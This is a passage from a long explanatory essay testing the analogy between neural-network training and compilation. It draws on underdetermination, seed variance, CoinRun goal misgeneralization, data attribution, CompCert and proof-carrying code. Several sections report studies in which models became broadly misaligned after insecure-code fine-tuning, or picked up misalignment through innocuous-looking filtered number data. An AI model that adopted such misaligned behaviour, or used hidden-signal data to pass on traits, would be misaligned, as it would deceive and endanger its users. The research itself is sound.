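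Control experiments showed that the content of the data caused the misalignment, not fine-tuning itself. Models trained in nearly the same way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the comparison on four model families (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models from Alibaba), using the same training recipe for secure and insecure code within each family. In all four, alignment scores fell after training on insecure code.

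However, the effect does not appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where deception on one benchmark rose by 23.1 percentage points, but also cites work that found no misalignment when Qwen3-32B was trained on insecure code. The same paper reports that models with better alignment scores before fine-tuning tended to lose more, with a correlation of −0.60. The effect of the 6,000 examples therefore depends on the weights the model has before it is trained on them.

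### Two models that fit the same data

The experiments above support the first half of Karpathy's picture. The second half is harder to defend, and a model with two weights is enough to show why. Suppose that

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and that the only training example has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. The squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example perfectly, and there are infinitely many such pairs.

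The derivative of the loss is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2) for both weights, so gradient descent always changes both by the same amount. The difference w₁ − w₂ therefore keeps its starting value. If training starts from (0, 0), the difference is 0, and training ends at (1, 1), the only pair with that difference and a sum of 2. If it starts from (2, −2), the difference is 4, and training ends at (3, −1). With the step size of 0.25 from the one-weight example, both runs finish in one step.

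| | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before training | 4 | 4 |
| Weights after training | (1, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Loss after training | 0 | 0 |
| Output for (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Output for (5, 5) | 10 | 10 |
| Output for (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Output for (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The two training logs are identical. Testing on new inputs of the same kind, such as (5, 5), would not distinguish the models either, because they agree whenever the two inputs are equal. Everywhere else they differ by 2(x₁ − x₂), which can be arbitrarily large. Data like this can come from ordinary sources. For example, two thermometers in the same room would give matching readings until one broke.

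This is underdetermination, where many different functions fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for it in the kinds of systems companies use. They call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but aren't used in training. Both models in the table would pass such a test if the held-out inputs were all like (5, 5).

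To detect the problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, and checked that their held-out scores were about the same. They then gave the models stress tests of behaviour that the held-out examples do not cover. One kind of stress test compares accuracy across groups of people. Another uses data from a different source, such as a different camera. A third changes a single input in a way that should not matter and checks whether the output changes. The stress-test results varied with the arbitrary choice in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

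D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a more familiar kind of failure, in which the data themselves are misleading. For example, doctors had often drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a classifier trained on photographs of the lesions learned to rely on the ink. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data with different seeds can rely on different shortcuts, which misleading data alone would not explain. A developer who retrains a network with a new seed therefore cannot assume that the old stress-test results still apply.

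### Seed variation in language models

The 2020 study predates today's large language models, whose much larger training text might do more to determine what the weights compute. More recent studies partly support this. *PolyPythias* (2025) analysed 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed set both the starting weights and the order of the data. Training followed much the same course whatever the seed, apart from a few outlier runs.

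Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked more closely at what the models predict. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The team compared these probabilities between models with different seeds, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p · ln(p / q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to the same token, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero if the models agree completely. If one model gives two words equal chances and the other gives them 90% and 10%, it is about 0.51.

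At the start, all the models give nearly uniform predictions. Their predictions then become much more alike, diverge sharply, and slowly converge again. Larger models complete this last phase faster, and the smaller ones in the study never complete it. Models agree sooner and more reliably on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry content. This may be because the training text contains fewer examples of each rare word, which would leave more room for their predictions to differ.

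*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies whether language models benefit from early training on an artificial language of nested brackets. Without the bracket training, three seeds of a larger model, with 3 billion weights, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a collection of standard tests. With it, the scores rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The seed made little difference to these averages, but on a test of grammar the effect of the bracket training ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A researcher who ran only one seed could therefore conclude that the training slightly harms grammar or that it helps, depending on the seed.

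Smaller models are less stable. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) ran a similar experiment three times with models of 154 million weights and found that the same setup often helped in one run and hurt in another. Fine-tuning on small datasets can also be erratic. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on a test of whether one sentence follows from another and found a variance in accuracy of 18.22. This is a standard deviation of a little over 4 percentage points, enough to reverse many published comparisons between methods.

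Similar averages are also weaker evidence of similar behaviour than they seem. Two models that each answer 54 out of 100 questions correctly could share as few as 8 of those correct answers. Most of these studies also use standard tests, whereas D'Amour and colleagues found their differences in tests designed to go beyond the training distribution. To settle how much the seed matters in large models, researchers would need to train one repeatedly and stress-test the results. Such runs are so expensive that the 3-billion-weight study used a single run for most of its experiments.

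### A goal that every seed got wrong

Retraining with a new seed does not always reveal underdetermination. Sometimes many functions fit the data, but training arrives at much the same one every time, and it is not the one the developers wanted.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), in which a network learned to play the video game CoinRun through reinforcement learning. This kind of training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The network controls a character that starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

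The team then put the coin in random places. The character still ran and jumped skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same rewards, so reward could not have favoured one over the other, however long the training on those levels continued. The reward was also correct, since the character received it for getting the coin, as the developers intended.

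Langosco and colleagues report that this behaviour was consistent across several random seeds, although the character picked up misplaced coins a little more often than if they had been invisible. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, suggests that an agent might do slightly better than expected because it is good at staying alive. "Go right" is also an interpretation, since the network might instead have learned to head for the tall wall beside the coin. The team needed further experiments to decide between the two.

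They found the same pattern in other games. A mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. In another maze, a network trained to reach a yellow diagonal line then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape. It isn't obvious which choice is correct, and the developers would have to decide whether they had meant "yellow" or "line".

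Small changes to the data made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the character went for the coin far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the network to find coins elsewhere too. The 2023 paper claims a solution that needs no new rewards, but its method continues training in the levels where the coin has moved, so it also relies on situations in which the two goals call for different behavior.

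In the two-weight model, the matching fix is to add a second example with the input (1, 0) and the target 1. Only the weights (1, 1) fit both examples, and training now ends there from either starting point. But whoever adds the example must already have noticed the ambiguity and know that the right answer is 1, and the original dataset contained neither piece of information.

### Why a dataset cannot be read like source code

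If the data were a program, people should be able to read them and predict what the network will do. Each line of a program has a defined meaning. A line that adds one to a counter does so in every program where it appears, and a reader can combine the meanings of the lines to predict the result.

A training example has no such meaning, as the two-weight model shows. If training starts from (2, −2), adding the example with input (1, 0) and target 1 changes the final weights from (3, −1) to (1, 1). If training starts from (0, 0), the same example changes nothing, because the trained model would have output 1 for that input anyway. An example with input (5, 5) and target 10 changes nothing from either starting point. An example's effect depends on the other examples and on where training began.

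The same is true of real datasets. In one control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code in the answers but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for code with security holes, for instance for teaching. Unlike the models trained with the original requests, these models did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intention the answers seem to express matters, but they say that much about the mechanism remains unexplained.

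Training data can change a model in unexpected ways even when a careful reader would find nothing in it to object to. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model produced sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed every sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions a related result, in which training on outdated bird names caused unexpected shifts in the identity that a model adopts.

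Researchers have nevertheless become much better at working out, after training, which examples mattered. In this field, called data attribution, they study how a model's answer would change if certain examples had been left out of training. Removing the examples and retraining would show this, but doing so for many sets of examples takes far too much computation, so researchers try to predict the result from the original run.

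One approach uses a derivative to estimate the effect of removing a training example. Suppose a model can only output a single constant, and it trains on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the squared error. It learns their average, 3. Now give the 6 an adjustable importance a, where 1 means that it counts fully and 0 means that it is absent. The model's output becomes (3 + 6a) / (2 + a), whose derivative at a = 1 is 1, so we would predict that removing the 6 lowers the output by 1, to 2. The actual output would be 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The prediction is rough because the 6 is a third of the dataset, and it improves as each example becomes a smaller share of the data.

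For a neural network, the calculation has to go back through every step of training, since an example that changes the weights early on affects all the later steps. Randomness adds a further difficulty, because if each training run gives a different model, one can only predict the average effect over many runs. *MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, avoids this problem by holding the randomness fixed and predicting the effect on one specific model. The weights are then a function of the data, as in the map T, so removing an example has a definite effect. The method estimates this effect by differentiating through the whole training run. According to the paper, it "nearly perfectly predicts" the effect of removing training data, in language models as well as image classifiers.

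MAGIC's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, because each prediction to be explained requires a separate pass through the training run. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. They picture a large table of influences, with a row for every prediction and a column for every training example. MAGIC calculates one row at a time. Chen and colleagues instead take a small number of measurements and reconstruct the rest of the table from them. In tests at several training scales, their two methods performed well against existing ones for the same amount of computation.

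These results weaken the objection that nobody can trace a network's behaviour to its data. An investigator can now estimate which documents led a given model to its answer to a given question. But the investigator needs the finished training run and has to choose the question. The method would help explain why a model recommended something dangerous after someone had seen it do so. It does not list the dangerous things the model might recommend, which is what one would want from reading a program.

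### What the architecture and the optimizer favour

Supporters of the metaphor can fairly object that the two-weight example is contrived. Nobody has a reason to start training from (2, −2). Starting at or near zero is far more natural and leads to (1, 1), which treats both inputs alike. They can also argue more generally that it hardly matters that many functions fit the data if the architecture and the optimizer make some of them far more likely than others. Researchers call this tendency an inductive bias.

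For linear models like this one, the bias can be described exactly. Zhang and colleagues explain that gradient descent from zero can only reach weights that are combinations of the training inputs. Among all the weights that fit the data perfectly, it therefore ends at those with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The norm of (1, 1) is about 1.41 and that of (3, −1) is about 3.16. A linear method that follows the same rule fitted every MNIST training image exactly and misclassified only 1.2% of the test images, although infinitely many other solutions would have fitted the training images equally well.

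A small norm does not explain why a solution works well, however. When Zhang and colleagues transformed the images before training, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to about 390, while the test error fell by half. So even when we know exactly which solution the optimizer will find, we cannot infer from this how well that solution will work on new images.

Work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues' name for the effect of training on insecure code, provides evidence of strong biases in language models. A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing in any other way, but a broad change of character is easier to learn, according to research by Soligo and colleagues cited in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer one fine-tuning run towards other solutions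 by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that combined a similar or lower training loss with better alignment on unrelated questions. They could also partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, which suggests that the original weights already favour some outcomes.

Biases of this kind explain why the results of training are not random, including the similar loss curves in *PolyPythias* and the fact that every seed in CoinRun learned to run to the right. But this reply also weakens the claim it defends, because if the architecture, the optimizer and the earlier weights settle whatever the data leave open, then they are part of the program too, and "data-determined" is the wrong description.

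There is also no reason for these biases to match what developers want. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn whichever goal is easier to learn, for example because it depends on simpler features, and in CoinRun this was the wrong goal. Training data can also override a bias. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* points out that if networks could learn only simple rules, they would have made many errors on the randomly labelled training images, and they made almost none. No formula gives the favoured solution for large networks in advance, as one does for linear models. Betley and colleagues expected their model to learn only the coding task, and found by questioning it that it had learned more.

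## Is training like a correct compiler given an unspecified program?

Training might resemble compilation in a way that matters for proofs, even though nobody can read a dataset the way they would read source code. Even a compiler proved correct will turn a bad program into a bad executable (the file of instructions the processor runs). Similarly, a model that misbehaves after a flawless training run could be a faithful translation of a program that nobody specified. Whether this comparison works depends on what a correct compiler guarantees.

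### What CompCert guarantees

Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) presents CompCert, which translates a large subset of the C programming language into assembly code, a readable form of a processor's instructions. The compiler and its proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq.

The main theorem is about observable behaviour, which includes everything a program reads and writes, and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong when it does something that has no defined meaning in C, such as reading past the end of an array. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, running time and memory use do not count as observable.

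One might expect the theorem to require that the source program S and the executable E have exactly the same behaviours. Leroy explains why this would be too strict. C leaves the order of some calculations open, so the compiler has to choose one. And if a program divides by zero but never uses the result, an optimizing compiler may remove the division, in which case the executable carries on where the source would have gone wrong. The requirement is therefore weaker:

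if S cannot go wrong, then every behaviour of E is a behaviour of S.

This is semantic preservation. If a program computes 100/n and nothing prevents n from being 0, the program doesn't meet the condition on S, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the executable. The theorem also allows the compiler to produce no code. Leroy points out that a compiler that never produced code would satisfy the theorem, although it would be useless.

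Engineers mostly care whether the executable does its job. If Spec is the set of behaviours they would accept, a corollary follows:

if S satisfies Spec, then E satisfies Spec.

The proof is short. To satisfy Spec, a program must never go wrong and must have only acceptable behaviours. So if S satisfies Spec, it never goes wrong, which is the theorem's condition. Every behaviour of E is then also a behaviour of S, and is therefore acceptable.

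However, someone has to show separately that S satisfies Spec. Suppose a programmer wants a thermostat to turn the heating on below 18 degrees, but types > instead of <. The program has no undefined behavior in C, so semantic preservation holds, and the executable turns the heating on above 18 degrees. An engineer who tried to prove that the source met its specification would have found the mistake. If nobody had written a specification, there would have been nothing to prove, and the compiler would still have been correct.

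### Matching the parts

The obvious way to apply this to training is as follows.

| Compiling a C program | Training a network |
|---|---|
| Source program | Training data |
| Definition of the C language | No obvious counterpart |
| Compiler | Training pipeline |
| Executable | Trained weights |
| Processor | Code that runs the network |
| Specification of the application | What the developers want the network to do |

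The comparison correctly distinguishes a bug in the tool, whether compiler or training pipeline, from a mistake in its input. Checking the tool only helps with the first. The comparison also matches how developers work. When they find a mistake, they usually change the source or the data and run the tool again, rather than edit the executable or individual weights by hand.

The compiler analogy also suggests a reason to verify training pipelines. Leroy worried that a compiler bug could undo the work of people who had carefully verified their source code. A bug in a data loader could likewise undo months of careful work on a dataset.

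A verified compiler is useful mainly because it lets people check the source and then trust the executable. For training, this would mean checking the data and then trusting the weights. The experiment with number sequences is a counterexample, because the filtered data passed the researchers' check and could still make a model misaligned.

### Why preservation is trivial for a dataset

Semantic preservation is a substantive claim because C programs have a meaning that does not depend on any compiler. In C, dividing the integer 7 by the integer 2 gives 3, so a compiler that produces code giving 4 is wrong by the language standard. CompCert's website cites a 1995 report of integer division defects in 12 of 20 commercial compilers. It also cites a later study in which Yang and colleagues tested compilers on randomly generated C programs and found that every one silently produced wrong code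 for some of them. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could no longer find such errors, despite using about six years of processor time to look for them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, a specification supplies the standard by which a device works or malfunctions. If a device's function is simply whatever the device does, it cannot malfunction. Miller gives the example of Python in *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts*. People find bugs in CPython, the usual software for running Python. This would make no sense if a Python program meant whatever CPython does with it, so something outside CPython must determine what Python programs mean.

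Now suppose that a dataset D is a program, and write M(D) for its meaning, a function that gives an output for every possible input. Training preserves this meaning if the learned function f_W equals M(D). But there is no language standard for datasets from which to work out M(D). If we define it as whatever training produces, the claim becomes

f_W = f_W,

which is true of any training program, including a broken one. Suppose that a faulty data loader reverses the sign of every target. Given the example (1, 2), the one-weight model would then learn y = −2x instead of y = 2x. By this definition, the faulty pipeline preserves the meaning of the data just as well as the correct one does, since each defines the meaning by its own output.

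A defender of the analogy could reply that the definition should use the mathematical training procedure, not the software that runs. The faulty loader then fails the test, because the published procedure does not reverse any signs. This is a good reply, and the theorems about gradient code and execution plans are substantive for the same reason. But the source program is now the procedure with its data, starting weights and settings, and its meaning is the function that the procedure would produce. To use the corollary, someone would have to show that this function satisfies Spec before relying on the weights. For a large network, that usually requires training it first, so checking the source would amount to checking the weights.

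Compiler researchers have met a small version of this problem. CompCert's original proof did not cover the parser, which turns program text into a structured form for the rest of the compiler. Leroy doubted that anyone could easily define a correct parser, because it was unclear what the text could mean other than what the parser's output meant.

Jourdan, Pottier and Leroy (2012), in *Validating LR(1) Parsers*, solved this problem by using a grammar, a list of rules for forming valid programs, as the specification. An unverified tool generates the parser, and a checker that they proved correct then compares it with the grammar. If the parser passes, it accepts every text that the grammar allows and no others. Someone still has to make sure that the grammar is the grammar of C, but a parser that doesn't match the grammar now counts as wrong. The same solution for a dataset would require someone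 to write down, separately from the training program, what the network should do with inputs that are not in the data.

### What the examples do require

A dataset has some independent meaning, because each labelled example specifies the output a network should give for a certain input, and the network can fail to give it. The Inception network trained on randomly labelled ImageNet pictures, for instance, predicted something other than the assigned label for nearly 5% of its training examples. The claim that a network reproduces its examples can therefore be false, and it is easy to check.

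But a learner should not always match its training examples. If one photograph of a cat among a thousand is labeled "dog", a good classifier will still call it a cat. A compiler must preserve even obvious mistakes, so if the thermostat's source code contains > by mistake, the compiler must still translate it as >.

Fitting the training examples is not enough. A lookup table that stores every example and answers 0 to everything else fits the whole dataset but has learned nothing. The thermostat's single line of code, by contrast, covers every temperature, including ones nobody tested. A compiler has nothing left to determine once it has accounted for all of its source, but a learner is useful only if it also gives good answers to inputs that are not in its examples.

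### Checking each translation

CompCert relies on a proof about the compiler, done once before anyone uses it. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, in *Translation Validation* (1998), had objected that this approach discourages improvements, because every revision of the compiler means redoing the proof. They suggested checking each translation afterward instead. An analyzer compares the source with the compiled code and produces either a proof that the code implements the source, which a simple proof checker then confirms, or an example where the two behave differently.

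They demonstrated this with SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to their surroundings. One short SIGNAL program reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads the next, so the inputs 3 and 5 give 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The compiler turns it into a C loop with several intermediate steps that are not in the original. The analyzer therefore compares the two programs only at one point in each pass through the loop, where their variables should agree.

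CompCert uses the same idea for register allocation, which assigns a program's values to the processor's few fast storage slots. An unverified routine produces an assignment, and a verified checker makes sure that no two values needed at the same time share a slot. Leroy shows that an unverified compiler with a verified checker gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler.

Applied to training, this approach would not require a proof about gradient descent, because the analyzer does not depend on how the output was produced. TrainVerify already does something similar when it checks each execution plan against the undivided model. But Pnueli and colleagues first require a common framework that gives a meaning to both the source and the output. A plan and an undivided model fit into one because both describe calculations on the same inputs. Weights define an output for every input, but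 a dataset does so only for its examples. A validator that compared the two could report how many examples the network gets right, which developers already know as training accuracy.

### Checking the output against a property

Proof-carrying code can be checked without a source program. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes an operating system that has to run code from an untrusted supplier. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends the code with a formal proof that the code obeys it. The operating system checks the proof before running the code.

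Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) gives the example of a function that adds up the numbers in a list. The programmer wrote and optimized it by hand in assembly code, without a compiler. The policy requires the function to read only valid memory addresses and to leave an integer in a certain register when it ends. A program calculates a logical formula from the code and the policy, and if the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The code's supplier has to prove the formula. The recipient recalculates the formula and checks the supplied proof, which is much easier than finding one. If someone tampers with the code or the proof and the check still succeeds, the code still obeys the policy.

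The policy does not require the integer to be the sum of the list, so a function that always returned 0 would satisfy it. In neural network terminology, the policy is a property, not a full specification.

Formal verification of trained networks works in much the same way, as the model with two weights shows. Suppose we require the output to lie between 0 and 2 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The weights (1, 1) satisfy this requirement, because the output is the sum of two numbers that are each at most 1. The weights (3, −1) do not, because the input (1, 0) gives 3. We could not tell these two models apart from the training logs, but we can by checking their weights against the requirement, without any information about the data or the optimizer. Like Necula's policy, the requirement still allows many different models, including one with weights (0, 0), which ignores its input.

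Proof-carrying code is therefore a closer model for verifying weights than either CompCert or translation validation. However, the supplier of ordinary code often knows why it is safe, and the certifying compilers Leroy describes can use information about the source to produce a proof along with the executable. Standard training produces no such proof, so someone has to find one by analysing the finished weights, which can be slow even for small networks. The recipient also needs a policy that a computer can check, and nobody has defined dangerous advice exactly, as has been done for valid memory addresses.

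### Compiling a description into weights

Some researchers now use the word "compile" literally to describe training. *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) presents a system that turns a plain-English description into a small neural function, such as one that separates emails needing immediate attention from those that can wait. Two large language models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, write examples that fit the description. The public version uses 2,400 different examples. The system then trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make a fixed language model with 0.6 billion weights behave like the examples. The process takes about 51 seconds on a fast GPU. Developers can store the result as a file and use it like any other function, without calling the large models again.

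The compiler analogy fits this system better than it fits ordinary training. The source is the description, and the dataset is an intermediate product, like a program in one of CompCert's eight intermediate languages. People can understand the description without running the system, so if the function marks a newsletter as urgent, they can tell that something went wrong in the translation. It therefore makes some sense to ask whether the translation preserved the description's meaning, as it would for the longer documents in which AI companies describe how a whole model should behave.

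But English has no mathematical definition like C's, so Deng and colleagues can't prove that their compiler is correct. Instead, they measure the quality of the functions it produces. On the FuzzyBench-Hard test set, 83.6% of the functions' outputs were correct. The group's earlier, faster compiler, which takes seconds because a larger model predicts the adapter directly from the description, scored 22.4%.

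The test set exaggerates the difference between the two systems on typical tasks, because it consists of descriptions on which the fast compiler never matched the reference answer exactly. GPT-5.5 also wrote some of the training examples and then judged the answers. If it misread a description, the function could learn the same misreading and the judge might accept it. This is less worrying because its verdicts agreed with the researchers' on 97.7% of 128 answers.

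*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the fast compiler, defines the aim as an output that approximately equals the intended one. Its main system matched the reference answer exactly 73.78% of the time on a broader test set. In a separate experiment, the researchers altered the descriptions but not the inputs. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 66.1% with paraphrased descriptions, and to 63.3% with several kinds of noise combined. These drops are small, but changing a C program's layout or renaming its variables does not change its meaning at all, and CompCert's theorem covers every version.

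The descriptions also leave some room for interpretation. When people answered 100 of the test questions using only the descriptions, they agreed with the reference answer 92 times. How the system resolves these ambiguities depends on the models that write the examples. In a development test with the same descriptions and the same number of examples, accuracy was 74.6% when GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the examples and 85.1% when GPT-5.5 wrote a third of them.

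For applications that need guaranteed correctness, Deng and colleagues recommend checking the outputs or leaving control to ordinary code. In one of their demonstrations, a trained function translates requests such as "jump twice, then dance" into a small language of actions for an animated character, and the browser checks that the result is valid before carrying it out. The function produced the expected actions for 43 of 44 test requests. The browser's check can stop a malformed command, but it would accept a valid one that makes the character dance before jumping.

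### Two other analogies

Training also resembles program synthesis from examples, in which a tool searches for a program that gives the right output for each of a user's examples. Spreadsheets do this when they fill in the rest of a column from the first few entries a user types. If the synthesizer is correct, its program matches the examples. This guarantee is not trivial, because the examples exist independently of the tool, but it does not cover other inputs.

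The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined an extreme case, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which an operation called "quus" agrees with addition on every sum a person has ever done but differs on others. Nothing in the person's past calculations shows whether they meant "plus" or "quus". A synthesizer given only those calculations can't distinguish the two either, so it needs some preference, such as one for shorter programs, to choose addition.

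Training is only partly like program synthesis. A synthesizer normally matches every example exactly and returns a program that people can read, whereas training only reduces the average error and returns a list of weights. A synthesizer's designers can also write down how it chooses among programs that fit the examples, but nobody has a complete description of which solutions the architecture and the optimizer make more likely.

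Training can also be compared to a correct search with a flawed objective, like a route planner that minimizes distance and sends a lorry down a footpath. This comparison describes some failures well. The optimizer that found y = −2x worked correctly, but the mistyped target gave it the wrong objective. A badly chosen reward can have the same effect in reinforcement learning.

However, the objective can also be right and still allow too many solutions, as the reward in CoinRun did. The weights (1, 1) and (3, −1) both have a loss of zero, so even a perfect search could return either. Such an objective is arguably flawed because it ignores inputs outside the training data, but repairing it would require someone to decide what the network should do with those inputs, which is again the problem of synthesis from examples.

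Program synthesis is therefore the best of the three comparisons for training on examples, except that a verified synthesizer guarantees a program that matches every example. A large network from a verified training pipeline may get some examples wrong, because gradient descent can stop at a poor solution, so developers still have to measure its training accuracy.

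## Could the missing specification be written?

Developers usually train a network because nobody has managed to write down rules for the task. Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) illustrates this with two functions. One takes a date and returns the next day's date. Its specification fits in a few lines, and any wrong date is a bug. The other takes a medical image and some facts about a patient and returns whether the patient has cancer. Its developers know what they want but cannot state a rule that gives the correct answer for every image. Kästner writes that "we use machine learning precisely because we do not have such specifications".

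The obstacle differs from task to task. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* gives "pedestrian" as an example of a concept that is hard to specify. The developers of a self-driving car have to decide whether the word covers a child on a scooter or someone pushing a bicycle, and even a settled definition in English would not give them a rule for recognizing a pedestrian from pixels. Cancer is a clearer concept, since a biopsy can often settle whether a patient has it, but nobody knows a formula for computing the answer from a medical image. When someone asks a chatbot for advice, many answers could be good, and people disagree about which ones are.

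However, a specification can leave out the method and allow more than one right answer. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, give the example "solve x³ − x = 0". The answers −1, 0 and 1 are all acceptable, and anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. In their terms, a statement specification describes what a task should achieve, and a solution specification describes how to check the result. The equation serves as both. The cancer function has a rough statement specification, but no solution specification that a program could apply to a new image.

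The obvious candidates for the missing specification are the loss function, the labelled data, a list of formal properties, and a plain-English description of the intended behaviour. A complete specification has to determine, for every possible input, which outputs are acceptable.

### The loss function

The loss is the most precise goal in the pipeline, but calculating it usually requires the right answer. For example, the squared error (wx − y)² can't be calculated at x = 3 without y. The usual loss for language models compares a prediction with the token that came next in the training text, so it is undefined for a prompt with no recorded continuation.

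One could instead define the goal as a low average loss over all the inputs the system will receive in use. This still requires a right answer for each input, and an average doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from serious ones. Kästner gives the example of a screening programme in which one person in 2,000 has cancer. A model that always answers "no cancer" is right 99.95% of the time but misses every patient who needs treatment.

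Some objectives need no recorded answer. If a network receives an equation and outputs a number, a program can substitute the number into the equation and measure how far the result is from zero. This score is a complete specification, because it separates acceptable from unacceptable outputs for every equation. Stoica and colleagues point out that some of the most impressive results of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, came in areas where people can define tasks this clearly. But a network can still fail to meet a complete specification, and in CoinRun the network learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

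For open-ended tasks, developers often train a second network, a reward model, to score the answers of the first. Stoica and colleagues call this a weak form of solution specification. A reward model scores any answer, including answers to questions outside the data. But its scores come from trained weights too, so someone would still have to specify which scores are right.

### The labelled data

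A labelled example specifies an output, though the label may be wrong. The difficulty is that the examples cover so few inputs. Each cropped CIFAR10 image in the random-label experiment consists of 2,352 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10⁵⁶⁶⁴ possible images, of which the training set labels 50,000. Most of the others are meaningless noise, but the recognisable pictures among them still vastly outnumber the examples.

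Software testers can easily generate more inputs, but have difficulty determining the right outputs for them, which they call the oracle problem. Kästner's course slides, *Model Testing beyond Accuracy* (2025), describe how testers get around it. They can compare a new date function with an existing one they trust, but tasks that require machine learning usually have no such reference. Sometimes they can start from the output. To test a program that splits numbers into prime factors, they multiply primes they have chosen, so they know the answer in advance. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars render a street scene in a simulator and test whether the network finds the objects they put there. The labels are right because the developers created the scene, but the test is only as good as the simulator. The slides describe the approach as less suitable for cancer prognosis, where nobody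 knows the relationship between input and output well enough to simulate it.

### Formal properties

People can often state some of the rules even when they cannot state all of them. Two of the examples in the slides concern a model f that decides whether an applicant x gets a loan:

f(x with gender set to male) = f(x with gender set to female)

if x has a credit score below 649, then f(x) = no.

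Both apply to every applicant, including those not in the training data. But a model that refuses everyone satisfies both. The bank could add a rule that certain applicants must get a loan, and then further rules for the applicants in between. Once the rules covered everyone, the bank would have a complete specification, but it would also have written its own lending policy and would hardly need to train a model.

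A plausible rule can still be wrong for some inputs. For a model that judges whether a film review is positive, one such rule is that changing "is" to "is not" should reverse the verdict. The rule works for "The film is good" but not for "The film is in French". The slides therefore treat many such tests as partial specifications with exceptions.

Two reasonable properties can also conflict. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes group fairness, under which different groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate, from individual fairness, under which similar people receive similar decisions. If one group has lower incomes on average, a bank may be able to equalise approval rates only by treating applicants with the same income differently. The bank has to decide which property it wants before anyone can check whether its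 model has it.

### ACAS Xu, a network with a reference

The aircraft network from the earlier example of a formal property is unusual because its developers could determine the right outputs without machine learning. ACAS Xu is a version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System for unmanned aircraft. Engineers first computed a large table of scores for the possible manoeuvres in each situation, then trained neural networks to approximate the table because networks take up much less memory. With a rule for filling in values between entries, such a table provides a reference output for every input.

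A much smaller table shows why the network still needs checking even with the reference. Suppose the only input is the distance d to another aircraft, and the table gives the score for "clear of conflict" minus the score for "turn". The system advises "clear of conflict" if this difference is 0 or more. Network A approximates the table with −1.1 + max(0, d − 1), and network B with −0.9 + max(0, d − 1).

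| Distance | Table | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| 1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Network B is off by only 0.2 everywhere, but at a distance of 2 it gives the opposite advice from the table.

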